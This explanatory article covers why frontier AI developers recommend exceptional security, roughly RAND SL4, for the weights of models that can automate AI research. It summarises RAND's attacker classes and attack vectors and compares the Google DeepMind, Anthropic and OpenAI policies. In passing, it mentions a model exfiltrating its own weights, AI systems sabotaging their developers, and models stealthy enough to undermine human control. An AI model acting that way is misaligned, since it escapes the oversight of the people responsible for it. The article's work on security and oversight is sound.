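# Why AI models that can automate AI research are thought to need exceptional security against theft

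## What is being protected, and against whom?

Several companies that build the most advanced AI models have published safety policies, and some of those policies call for unusually strong protection against theft once a model can speed up or automate AI research. The protection is for the model's weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's control, whether by an outside hacker, an employee or (a newer worry) the model itself.

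### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A thief who steals a finished model gets it without the chips, data and accumulated technique that went into training, and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both leading models of the time. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). That price somewhat understates what a thief might spend, because asking a few thousand questions costs little but running thousands of copies around the clock takes a large stock of chips. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, but RAND considers it harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might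 infer it from them.

A developer that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send text in and get text back through an application programming interface (API). Because every request passes through the developer's systems, its staff can log requests, filter them automatically and close the account of anyone who asks for help with an attack. If a thief steals the weights and runs the model on other servers, the developer can do none of this.

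Other safeguards are part of the model itself. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that tendency is stored in the weights, and further training can overwrite it. A paying customer can retrain a model only as far as the developer's service permits, whereas someone who has the weights can change them at will. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives this as a main reason to guard against exfiltration: access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

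A developer also cannot undo the theft. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice for a long time. Even if it tracks down one stolen copy, it cannot know how many others exist, because files are so easy to duplicate. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

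The techniques used to develop a model are a separate secret from its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these techniques are held in code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can pass them to an outsider in a short conversation. The weights of a leading model are easier to guard in one respect, because they take up terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data, and a watchful network team has some chance of noticing the transfer.

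### AI research capability, and the policies that track it

Much of AI research is done at a computer. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the training code, runs a small experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. A model's AI research capability is its ability to do these tasks or speed them up. A model with modest capability writes code that a researcher has asked for. A more capable model runs the experiments and interprets them. The most capable model also chooses the research directions, and people at most review the results.

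A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. "Frontier" models are those that match or exceed the best existing ones. The developer describes a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous ability at which ordinary precautions no longer suffice. It then tests its models for signs that they are approaching the threshold and prepares stronger safeguards for those that reach it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and eleven of the policies covered the security of weights. Six companies named AI research or self-improvement among the threats they track: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Companies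 first wrote these policies voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates two kinds of safeguard. Deployment mitigations, such as safety training and the monitoring of use, limit the harm that users can do with a model or that the model can do by misbehaving. Security mitigations stop people from copying the weights or tampering with them. Deployment mitigations mostly stop working once someone has stolen a copy, for the reasons given above, so they can't make up for a failure of security. Since 2025, the company has recommended particularly high security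 for models with strong AI research capability.

### Where the weights sit and who can reach them

A laboratory might run one model in three data centres and on a client's premises. The first data centre is where the laboratory trained the model. It still holds the finished weights and many versions saved during training, and researchers there still adjust and study the model. The second runs the model for the laboratory's own employees, who use it to write code, and the third serves paying customers over the internet. One large client has insisted on running the model on its own premises. Together, these sites include the five environments that RAND considered in its report: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and on-premises deployment.

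Each of these places holds a complete copy, and a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. The speaker in *Security*, a presentation published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops as well, but expects the practice to fade.

The laboratory's customers can use the model without access to its weights, because they receive only its output. Quite a few other people can get closer to the weights. Engineers who maintain the servers may be able to read the files directly, and researchers who retrain the model may need to. Administrators control permissions, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can grant himself access. Technicians at a cloud company may be able to physically handle the machines, which also run code from the laboratory's software suppliers. The model itself can also get closer to the weights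 if employees let it run commands on the laboratory's own systems.

RAND's urgent recommendations therefore include gathering all copies of the weights into a small number of monitored systems and cutting the number of people with authorised access. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to cut. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to roughly the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A partial solution is to put a narrow software interface between the staff and the weights. Most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights, so researchers could run and adjust the model through an interface that has no function for copying them.

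### The routes in

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They sorted them into nine categories. Four of these cover familiar kinds of computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, undermining the access control system, and going around it (through a forgotten copy with weaker protection, for instance). AI-specific attacks form a category of their own, which takes in flaws in machine learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. The remaining four are:

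- access to data or networks that are hard to reach, including by eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- compromise of suppliers
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of a recruit in a job at the company

The laboratory cannot offset weakness in one category with strength in another. It may secure every server at the customer site and still lose the model to an employee at the training site who is allowed to copy it.

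RAND found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority of the attack vectors. It also included some, mainly AI-specific, that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a small number of advanced methods that several experts vouched for without being able to point to a public case. The public record may understate the problem, since many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

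The experts also scored how feasible each vector is for attackers of different strengths. They judged eight of the 38 likely infeasible for criminal syndicates and anyone weaker, but feasible for states. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. The scores for the strongest attackers are less reliable, because the experts disagreed much more about them than about weaker attackers.

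### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind a particular operation: people, skill, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3, for example, should stop OC3 attackers. The table summarizes the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full.

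| Level | What a system at this level should stop | Rough upper bound on the attacking operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person with some professional skill, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | One broadly capable person with personal tools, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
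| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people from a range of professions, a year, $10 million, plus vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

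Much of the argument about AI research capability turns on the upper three levels, so their boundaries matter.

SL3 is the first level that accounts for insiders. RAND leaves them out of the threats that SL2 must stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An OC3 insider is someone such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher who decides to steal the model. If a foreign intelligence service has recruited the employee, RAND grades the whole operation, including the service's money, training and patience. The same engineer at the imaginary laboratory, with the same password, could therefore be part of an OC3 or an OC4 threat, depending on who is backing her.

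SL4 is meant to protect against states' routine operations. According to RAND, the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a company does not have to be especially important to attract one. SL5 is meant to protect against the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. The limits on staff and money both rise tenfold from OC3 to OC4. From OC4 to OC5, the staff limit rises tenfold again and the money limit a hundredfold. An intelligence agency could mount an OC4 operation against the laboratory this year and an OC5 operation next year without hiring anybody, simply because its government had come to want the weights more. Deciding whether a model needs SL4 or SL5 therefore largely means guessing how highly some government would rank it as a target.

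RAND defines SL3 and SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. Even a system that stops most operations can be breached if it is targeted often enough. If an SL4 system stopped 95 of every 100 standard operations (an invented figure) and faced ten independent operations over the years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, since both sides learn from each one, but RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation and that many attempts make a success more likely.

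### The goal of a level and the measures for reaching it

Each security level has a goal and a benchmark, which people often confuse. The goal, shown in the table, is to stop certain attackers. The benchmark is a list of concrete measures that RAND, after several rounds of consultation with its experts, estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. Each level's list includes the measures from the levels below it, and the lists quickly become demanding.

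To meet the SL3 benchmark, the imaginary laboratory would manage its weights centrally, let authorised staff use them only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It would also run a programme against insider threats and maintain two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the model.

SL4 would enforce the important limits in dedicated hardware instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the critical points. One such limit caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, a hardware technique that shields data while a processor is working on it, and for four independent layers instead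 of two.

SL5 requires eight layers of security. When not in production use, the weights would have to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, with rules strict enough to stop even staff with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The goals are fairly clear, but which measures would achieve them is a matter of expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the highest levels. They largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A laboratory could therefore implement every measure on the SL4 list without anyone being able to show that it would keep out a leading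 intelligence agency. A laboratory might also reach the goal through measures that are not on the list. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expects them to need correction.

A statement that a model "needs SL4" can mean that the developer should install a particular set of controls, or that the weights should be secure against most standard operations by a leading state, by whatever means the developer chooses. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for a model that reaches a threshold, but says that it may choose the specific mitigations only at that point, based on the threats it then faces. This lets the policy adapt as attack and defence change, but it also leaves outsiders without a fixed list for checking whether the company has met the recommended level.

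## What security do developers' policies recommend for these models?

Google DeepMind recommends SL4, the level that should stop most routine operations by leading states, for a model that can do the work of its AI researchers. It recommends considerably less security for models that help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends roughly SL4 for automated AI research, but it recommends the same level for models that could help a team create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI uses two tiers of its own for AI research, biology and hacking alike. The exact recommendations depend on the version of each policy. Google DeepMind issued four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic issued nine between September 2023 and July 2026.

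### Google DeepMind

In version 1.0, from May 2024, Google DeepMind set two thresholds for AI research capability. A model would reach the lower one if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more hardware). It would reach the higher one if it could automate the whole research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. The company had drafted its own security scale, numbered 0 to 4, but had not yet decided which level each threshold required. At level 4, which the company equated with RAND's fifth level, people would generally have no access to the weights. Versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 do not recommend security that strong for any threshold.

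Google DeepMind replaced its own security levels with RAND's in version 2.0 of its policy, in February 2025, and assigned one to each threshold. The lower AI research threshold got SL3 and the higher one SL4. The thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons all got SL2. Google DeepMind has since changed the wording of the thresholds a good deal, but it still recommends higher security for AI research than for the other areas.

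| Version | Acceleration threshold | Automation threshold | CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, e.g. 3X algorithmic progress. No security level yet | Could fully automate AI research at a fraction of human labour costs. No security level yet | No security level yet; no manipulation threshold |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can speed up AI progress substantially, or has done so, e.g. 2x the 2020–2024 rate. **SL3** | Can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools. **SL4** | **SL2**; no manipulation threshold |
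| 3.0 (September 2025) | Has sped up AI progress substantially from historical rates. **SL3** | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. **SL4** | **SL2** for all three |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0. **SL3** | As in 3.0. **SL4** | **SL2+** for all three |

The names "acceleration" and "automation" date from version 3.0. The company had earlier called the two levels "uplift" and "autonomy", and before that levels 1 and 2.

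The acceleration threshold has become harder for outsiders to check. Under version 2.0, a model met the threshold if people could use it to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to double the 2020 to 2024 rate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the example, the dates and the word "can". A model now meets the threshold only once people have used it to develop AI and progress has sped up by a substantial but unstated amount. A very capable model that a laboratory trained and kept in storage could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. The doubling was also the only number outsiders could use to test the company's judgement, and the change log in version 3.1 gives no reason for its removal.

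The company may look at its own research progress as well as test results to judge whether a model has reached either threshold. For most dangerous capabilities, it has to assume that others may try harder than its own testers to draw them out of a model. It makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that than it does.

The automation threshold has changed mainly in how it treats cost. In 2024, a model had to be much cheaper than people. In early 2025, its cost had to be competitive with that of people who use AI tools, and since September 2025 it has had to cost about as much as the team it replaces. Each change made the cost requirement a little easier to meet. The phrase "any team of researchers at Google" is somewhat ambiguous, but it most naturally means that the model must be able to replace whichever team one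 picks.

#### Out of the misuse category

Google DeepMind listed AI research under misuse in the first two versions of its policy, meaning the harm that hostile people could do with a released or stolen model. In version 3.0, the company gave AI research its own section and described the danger more broadly, warning that this capability could, if not properly managed, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". That can happen even if the model is never released or stolen.

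The move changed Google DeepMind's rules for using models internally. For a misuse threshold, the company reviews its safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before releasing a model to outsiders. For an AI research threshold, version 3.0 added a review before large-scale internal use. Version 3.1 narrowed this to "high-risk" internal use, but the company gives automating AI research as one of its two examples of such use.

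In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also merged its sections on AI research and misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The merged section adds a lower threshold for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that the company cannot rule out that they would undermine human control. The section sets no fixed security level for this threshold. The company only has to judge that the security in place is adequate.

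#### From SL2 to "2+"

Version 3.1 narrowed the gap between AI research and the misuse risks. The new level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, "2+", starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The company's examples include:

- dedicated insider-risk teams, and background checks for staff with sensitive access
- a search of the training data for signs of tampering
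- isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs
- exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, and a response team on call around the clock

The attackers that 2+ is meant to address are much the same ones that separate SL3 from SL2 on RAND's scale, so it is hard to tell how far 2+ falls short of SL3. An SL3 system can likely thwart these attackers, whereas Google DeepMind makes the weaker claim that the extra measures in 2+ are "designed to address" the risks these attackers pose. Its description of SL3 is equally loose. The level "may include" the 2+ measures, along with steps to stop any one person from gaining access alone, to harden infrastructure and to prevent data from leaving. For SL4, the company adds isolating the weights, strengthening data centre security and reducing the number of points an attacker could reach.

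In practice, Google DeepMind's framework now recommends protection against criminals and insiders in nearly every category, and protection against states only when a model can automate AI research.

#### How firm the recommendations are

Google DeepMind thinks the whole field should apply at least these security levels, and it notes that its own security may often exceed them. The company may also accept less than it recommends. It considers a model that reaches an AI research threshold acceptable for further development or release if the weights have the recommended security, or if it judges their security adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what other developers give similar models. The model is also acceptable if the company judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

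The company's language on pausing was firmest in 2024. It wrote then that if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company "would" pause development or deployment, or take extra steps to keep the model from crossing the threshold without them. By February 2025, the policy said that the company's response plan "may" involve such a pause.

### Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and split it in two the following March, in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). At that time Anthropic graded its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect against thieves who do not work for a state, and ASL-4 was meant to protect against states.

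A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. A model would reach the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". This threshold required at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic expected that it might need more.

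Six weeks later, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the same two thresholds and the same standards. An appendix quantifies "dramatic acceleration" using effective compute, which counts gains from both more chips and better methods. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training computation, effective compute has grown tenfold.

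Anthropic estimated the yearly growth of effective compute between 2018 and 2024 from three sources. Developers used about 4.2 times as much computation each year, more efficient algorithms were worth a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run were worth about 3. The last figure was an informal estimate. Multiplied together, they give:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times per year

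This growth compounds, so doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of growth into one. That would multiply effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000, a much higher bar than doubling the yearly factor to 70. A model would therefore reach AI R&D-5 if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about a thousandfold in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

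#### What ASL-3 covered

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 cover different sets of attackers, despite the shared number. ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state programmes that target many organisations. It excluded about ten private groups with the resources of a state, and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

Version 2.2 narrowed the standard further. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded every insider who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Such a standard would not cover most of the imaginary laboratory's engineers, whereas RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access. Anthropic explained that the dangers it associated with AI R&D-4 came mainly from sabotage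 by AI systems inside the company and generally did not depend on theft.

The standards were binding on Anthropic, at least on paper. If it could not give a model ASL-3 security, it was to use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as storing the weights on a separate isolated network. If those failed, it was to delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

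#### The 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It separated what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it put security levels for future models among the recommendations. It also merged the two AI research thresholds into one, which it has since reworded twice.

In version 3.4, from July 2026, the threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. It extends beyond AI to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and more suited to what its models do well. A model can cross the threshold in either of two ways:

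- **Substitution.** The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what people cost.
- **Acceleration.** The company observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The second route now requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The previous baseline was the average of 2018 to 2024. Some readers of the February text had wondered whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant doubling what each researcher produces, and Anthropic (2026) says in its version history that it does not. The distinction is important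 because a laboratory's researchers could become twice as productive without its models improving twice as fast, for instance if the researchers are all waiting for the same chips.

For a model past the threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not make anyone, including teams backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this would "likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends matching security to the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime.

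The developer should also be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic counts its chief executive and most privileged technical staff among these insiders. ASL-3, the requirement for AI R&D-4 a year earlier, left out nearly all of these people, so the new recommendation is much stricter about insiders.

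Anthropic does not promise to meet any of these recommendations on its own, and its plan as a company includes no RAND level. It does promise to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, and to publish progress reports with at least one outside reviewer. It would delay its own development to meet the stronger recommendations only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Both companies' policies mention SL4, but neither company has unconditionally promised to reach it.

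### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (its name for AI research capability). The second version sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. According to the general definitions quoted in METR's comparison, a capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent".

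At the High level, a model must have appropriate security controls during development and robust safeguards before deployment. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. This difference is particularly important for AI research because a company can get most of the benefit of an automated researcher by using it in-house.

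OpenAI's general definitions don't specify a RAND security level, and they call for the same protection for self-improvement as for biology and hacking.

METR's comparison also covers the three remaining companies that tracked AI research in December 2025:

- **Amazon** listed automated AI research as one of three risks, beside CBRN weapons and hacking.
- **Microsoft** included it under "advanced autonomy", and grades each capability it tracks as low, medium, high or critical.
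- **Magic**, a company that develops coding models, described illustrative capability levels that would call for strong safeguards. It promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed a frontier coding model.

The other six companies had no such threshold. Meta and G42 covered only biological threats and cyberattacks, plus chemical threats in Meta's case. Naver and xAI covered the misuse of models and loss of control over them. Cohere covered malicious use and harmful outputs, such as malware and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA covered hacking, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Loss of control overlaps with what Google DeepMind and Anthropic fear from automated research, but a developer that tests only for loss of control could have a model that greatly speeds up AI research without triggering any extra security.

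California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but its clause on thresholds does not list which capabilities those thresholds must cover. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about how thresholds are defined. Companies that sign it must set measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates" would need more detail to count as measurable.

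### The policies compared

| Policy | AI research | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Acceleration: SL3. Automation: SL4 | SL2+ | SL2+ |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | AI R&D-4: ASL-3. AI R&D-5: ASL-4 or higher | Help for people with basic training: ASL-3. Help for state programmes: ASL-4 expected | No threshold; continuing assessment |
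| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026), industry-wide recommendations | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with full access | Known weapons: precautions against opportunistic theft. Novel weapons: roughly SL4 | No threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: appropriate security controls during development. Critical: safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | Same general rules | Same general rules |

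The thresholds differ even where the security levels match. Suppose a team of researchers costs a laboratory $10 million a year, and a model could do all their work for $40 million (both figures are invented). Anthropic would count the model's cost as competitive because it is within a factor of five. Google DeepMind probably would not, because its threshold requires approximately comparable costs. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore disagree for a while about whether SL4 applies.

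They could also disagree about a laboratory whose AI does most of the research while the pace of progress stays the same, perhaps because chips have become scarce and AI only just makes up for the shortage. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that this would not count as acceleration, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI, because a steady trend could well continue. Google DeepMind's current policy seems to exclude this case too, since it requires progress to have sped up. Version 1.0, in 2024, required only that a model could significantly accelerate research, so the same model might well have qualified then. Under both companies' policies, such a laboratory could still reach SL4 by the other route, if its models became able to replace its researchers outright.

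Google DeepMind's figures of 3X in 2024 and 2x in 2025 measure different things, so the smaller figure does not necessarily mean a lower bar. The first was about algorithms and the second about AI progress as a whole, which also depends on hardware. Anthropic's estimates allow a rough comparison. If research on algorithms and on post-training improvements ran three times as fast while hardware grew as before, effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.2 × 2.8³ × 3³, or about 2,500, in a year. That growth would take about 2.2 years at the ordinary rate. If only the work on algorithms ran three times as fast, a year would bring about 1.6 years' worth of progress. On these numbers, the 2025 example was about as demanding as the 2024 one, though the comparison is only illustrative because Google DeepMind has not defined progress in this way.

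The policies disagree most clearly on how AI research ranks against biological weapons. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for AI research, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for both. Part of the difference is that the two companies have different weapons capabilities in mind. Google DeepMind's only full CBRN threshold concerns help for actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic has a similar threshold, for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft at that level. For weapons, it reserves SL4 for models that could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a new weapon. Google DeepMind had a similar threshold in 2024, for models that help experts develop novel biological threats, but dropped it in version 2.0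 of its policy, before it had assigned a security level to any threshold.

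## Why protect these models more than ones that help with weapons or hacking?

A thief who steals a model that is good at hacking can use it to hack. A thief who steals a model that can do AI research could use it to build further models, and those might be good at hacking, at designing weapons, or at things nobody has thought to test for. No company has published the full argument for guarding such a model more closely, but the reasons scattered through the policies add up to roughly this:

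1. A model that can automate AI research lets its holder build models with every other dangerous capability, including some stronger than any current threshold describes.
2. The holder could do this faster than society can adapt.
3. Defenders can use AI to counter stolen hacking tools, but they may have no effective defence against someone whose AI keeps improving.
4. Capable states would therefore want the model, and they are the best thieves.
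5. The harm would be bad enough to justify security that slows a developer's research and raises its costs.

The first four are factual claims about events that nobody has yet seen, so the evidence for them is indirect. The fifth is a judgement about severity. The argument also works only if stronger security makes theft noticeably less likely, an assumption the policies leave unstated. If a determined state could take the weights at SL4 almost as easily as at SL3, no amount of harm from theft would justify paying for SL4.

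### The reasons developers give

Google DeepMind gives a short rationale beside each security level it recommends. The table sets out those in version 3.1 of its framework.

| Capability | Level | Reason for strong security | Reason not to go higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | SL2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a theft or leak could do great damage | The people the model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it |
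| Hacking | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated cyber defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
| Manipulation | SL2+ | None stated separately | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| AI research, acceleration | SL3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it | The speed-up should come from models integrated with workflows, which makes the weights alone less important |
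| AI research, automation | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other thresholds, perhaps with no effective defence | None stated, despite "substantial innovation costs" |

These levels do not rank the harms by severity. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than almost anything else on the list, but Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for CBRN weapons because it thinks the people likely to misuse a model this way would not be skilled at stealing one. For hacking, it expects skilled thieves but also expects defenders to adapt. A model that fully automates AI research is the only case where the company gives no reason for recommending weaker security.

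Some of these reasons are newer than the levels they support. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for the acceleration threshold without explaining why it didn't recommend a higher level. The point about workflows came later. It is sensible, because a laboratory's research also depends on its code, its experimental tools and the people who know how to use them. A model that could do a whole team's work might be able to rebuild much of that for a thief, which would explain why the company doesn't make the same allowance for automation.

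Google DeepMind's 2025 case against higher security for hacking models was also more tentative. The company wrote that the net harm from a theft was "relatively ambiguous", because cybersecurity might improve along with the models.

Anthropic gives reasons similar to the first two steps of the argument. When it added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, Anthropic warned of rapid, unpredictable advances that could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. It also thought the capability might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. In its current policy, Anthropic says that automating AI research could by itself speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats it lists, "and more", develop very quickly. Those threats include chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them.

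### From better AI to other dangers

Someone who steals a model that is good at designing pathogens can ask it about pathogens the same day, whereas someone who steals an automated AI researcher has to find the chips, run the research, train a new model and then misuse that one. Any of these steps could fail, and all of them take time in which the developer might notice the theft. Google DeepMind accounts for the need for chips by limiting its claim to thieves with "adequate computational resources".

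Better training methods also give a model some skills more easily than others. Hacking is probably among the easier skills to add, because a model can practise on software and a computer can immediately check whether an attack worked. A model that designs new weapons might need laboratory results that programming can't supply. The claim that AI research leads to every other dangerous capability is therefore more convincing for hacking than for biology, at least over a period of months.

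A model that can replace a team of AI researchers would probably already be good at hacking, since both jobs rely heavily on programming. A thief might therefore be able to hack with it directly, without first using it to build a hacking model. The policies treat hacking models and research models as separate cases, but a single stolen model could well be both. This strengthens the case for protecting it, though the extra protection would then be partly for its hacking ability.

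### Whether society could keep up

Whether AI research is moving too fast depends on whether people can prepare for dangerous capabilities before they arrive. Suppose hospitals need 24 months to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack. At the ordinary pace of research, the first model capable of the attack would arrive in 30 months, six months after the hospitals were ready. If automated research doubled the pace, the model would arrive in 15 months, and the hospitals would be exposed for nine months.

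Automation could speed up the preparations too. If AI systems wrote and tested most of the necessary software fixes, and this cut preparation time to 12 months, the hospitals would again be ready in time. But some preparations depend on clinical trials, construction or legislation, which better AI may not speed up much.

Governments can also influence how quickly society adapts. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 policy proposals for dealing with automated AI research. Some would move computing power and talent towards running AI and finding new uses for it, and others would speed up research on safety and society's resilience. If governments adopted such measures and they worked, a given acceleration in AI research would be less dangerous.

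Theft makes the problem of speed worse because it removes one way to slow AI development. A developer with the only copy of an automated researcher can pause its own work, or a government can order it to, but neither can stop a thief from continuing with a stolen copy. Google DeepMind presumably had this partly in mind in 2025 when it warned that "uncontrolled proliferation" of these capabilities could make it hard for society to manage the pace of AI development.

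However, AI could advance dangerously fast even inside a company whose weights are secure. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's concern that AI that improves itself without enough safeguards could advance faster than people can understand or supervise. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today.

The possible size of the acceleration is an empirical question, but deciding how much preparation is enough is partly a matter of judgement, because society has never been fully prepared for the attacks it already faces.

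### Whether defences could work

Google DeepMind recommends a lower security level for models that help with hacking, but this recommendation depends on defenders making good use of AI. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that the capabilities that help defenders find weaknesses, automate repairs and respond faster also let attackers work on a larger scale and with less skill.

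Defenders do have one advantage after a theft because the developer still has the original model. The developer can give software companies access to it so that they can find and fix the flaws the thief would have used. Each fix protects against every stolen copy, but only at organisations that install it, and many take months to do so.

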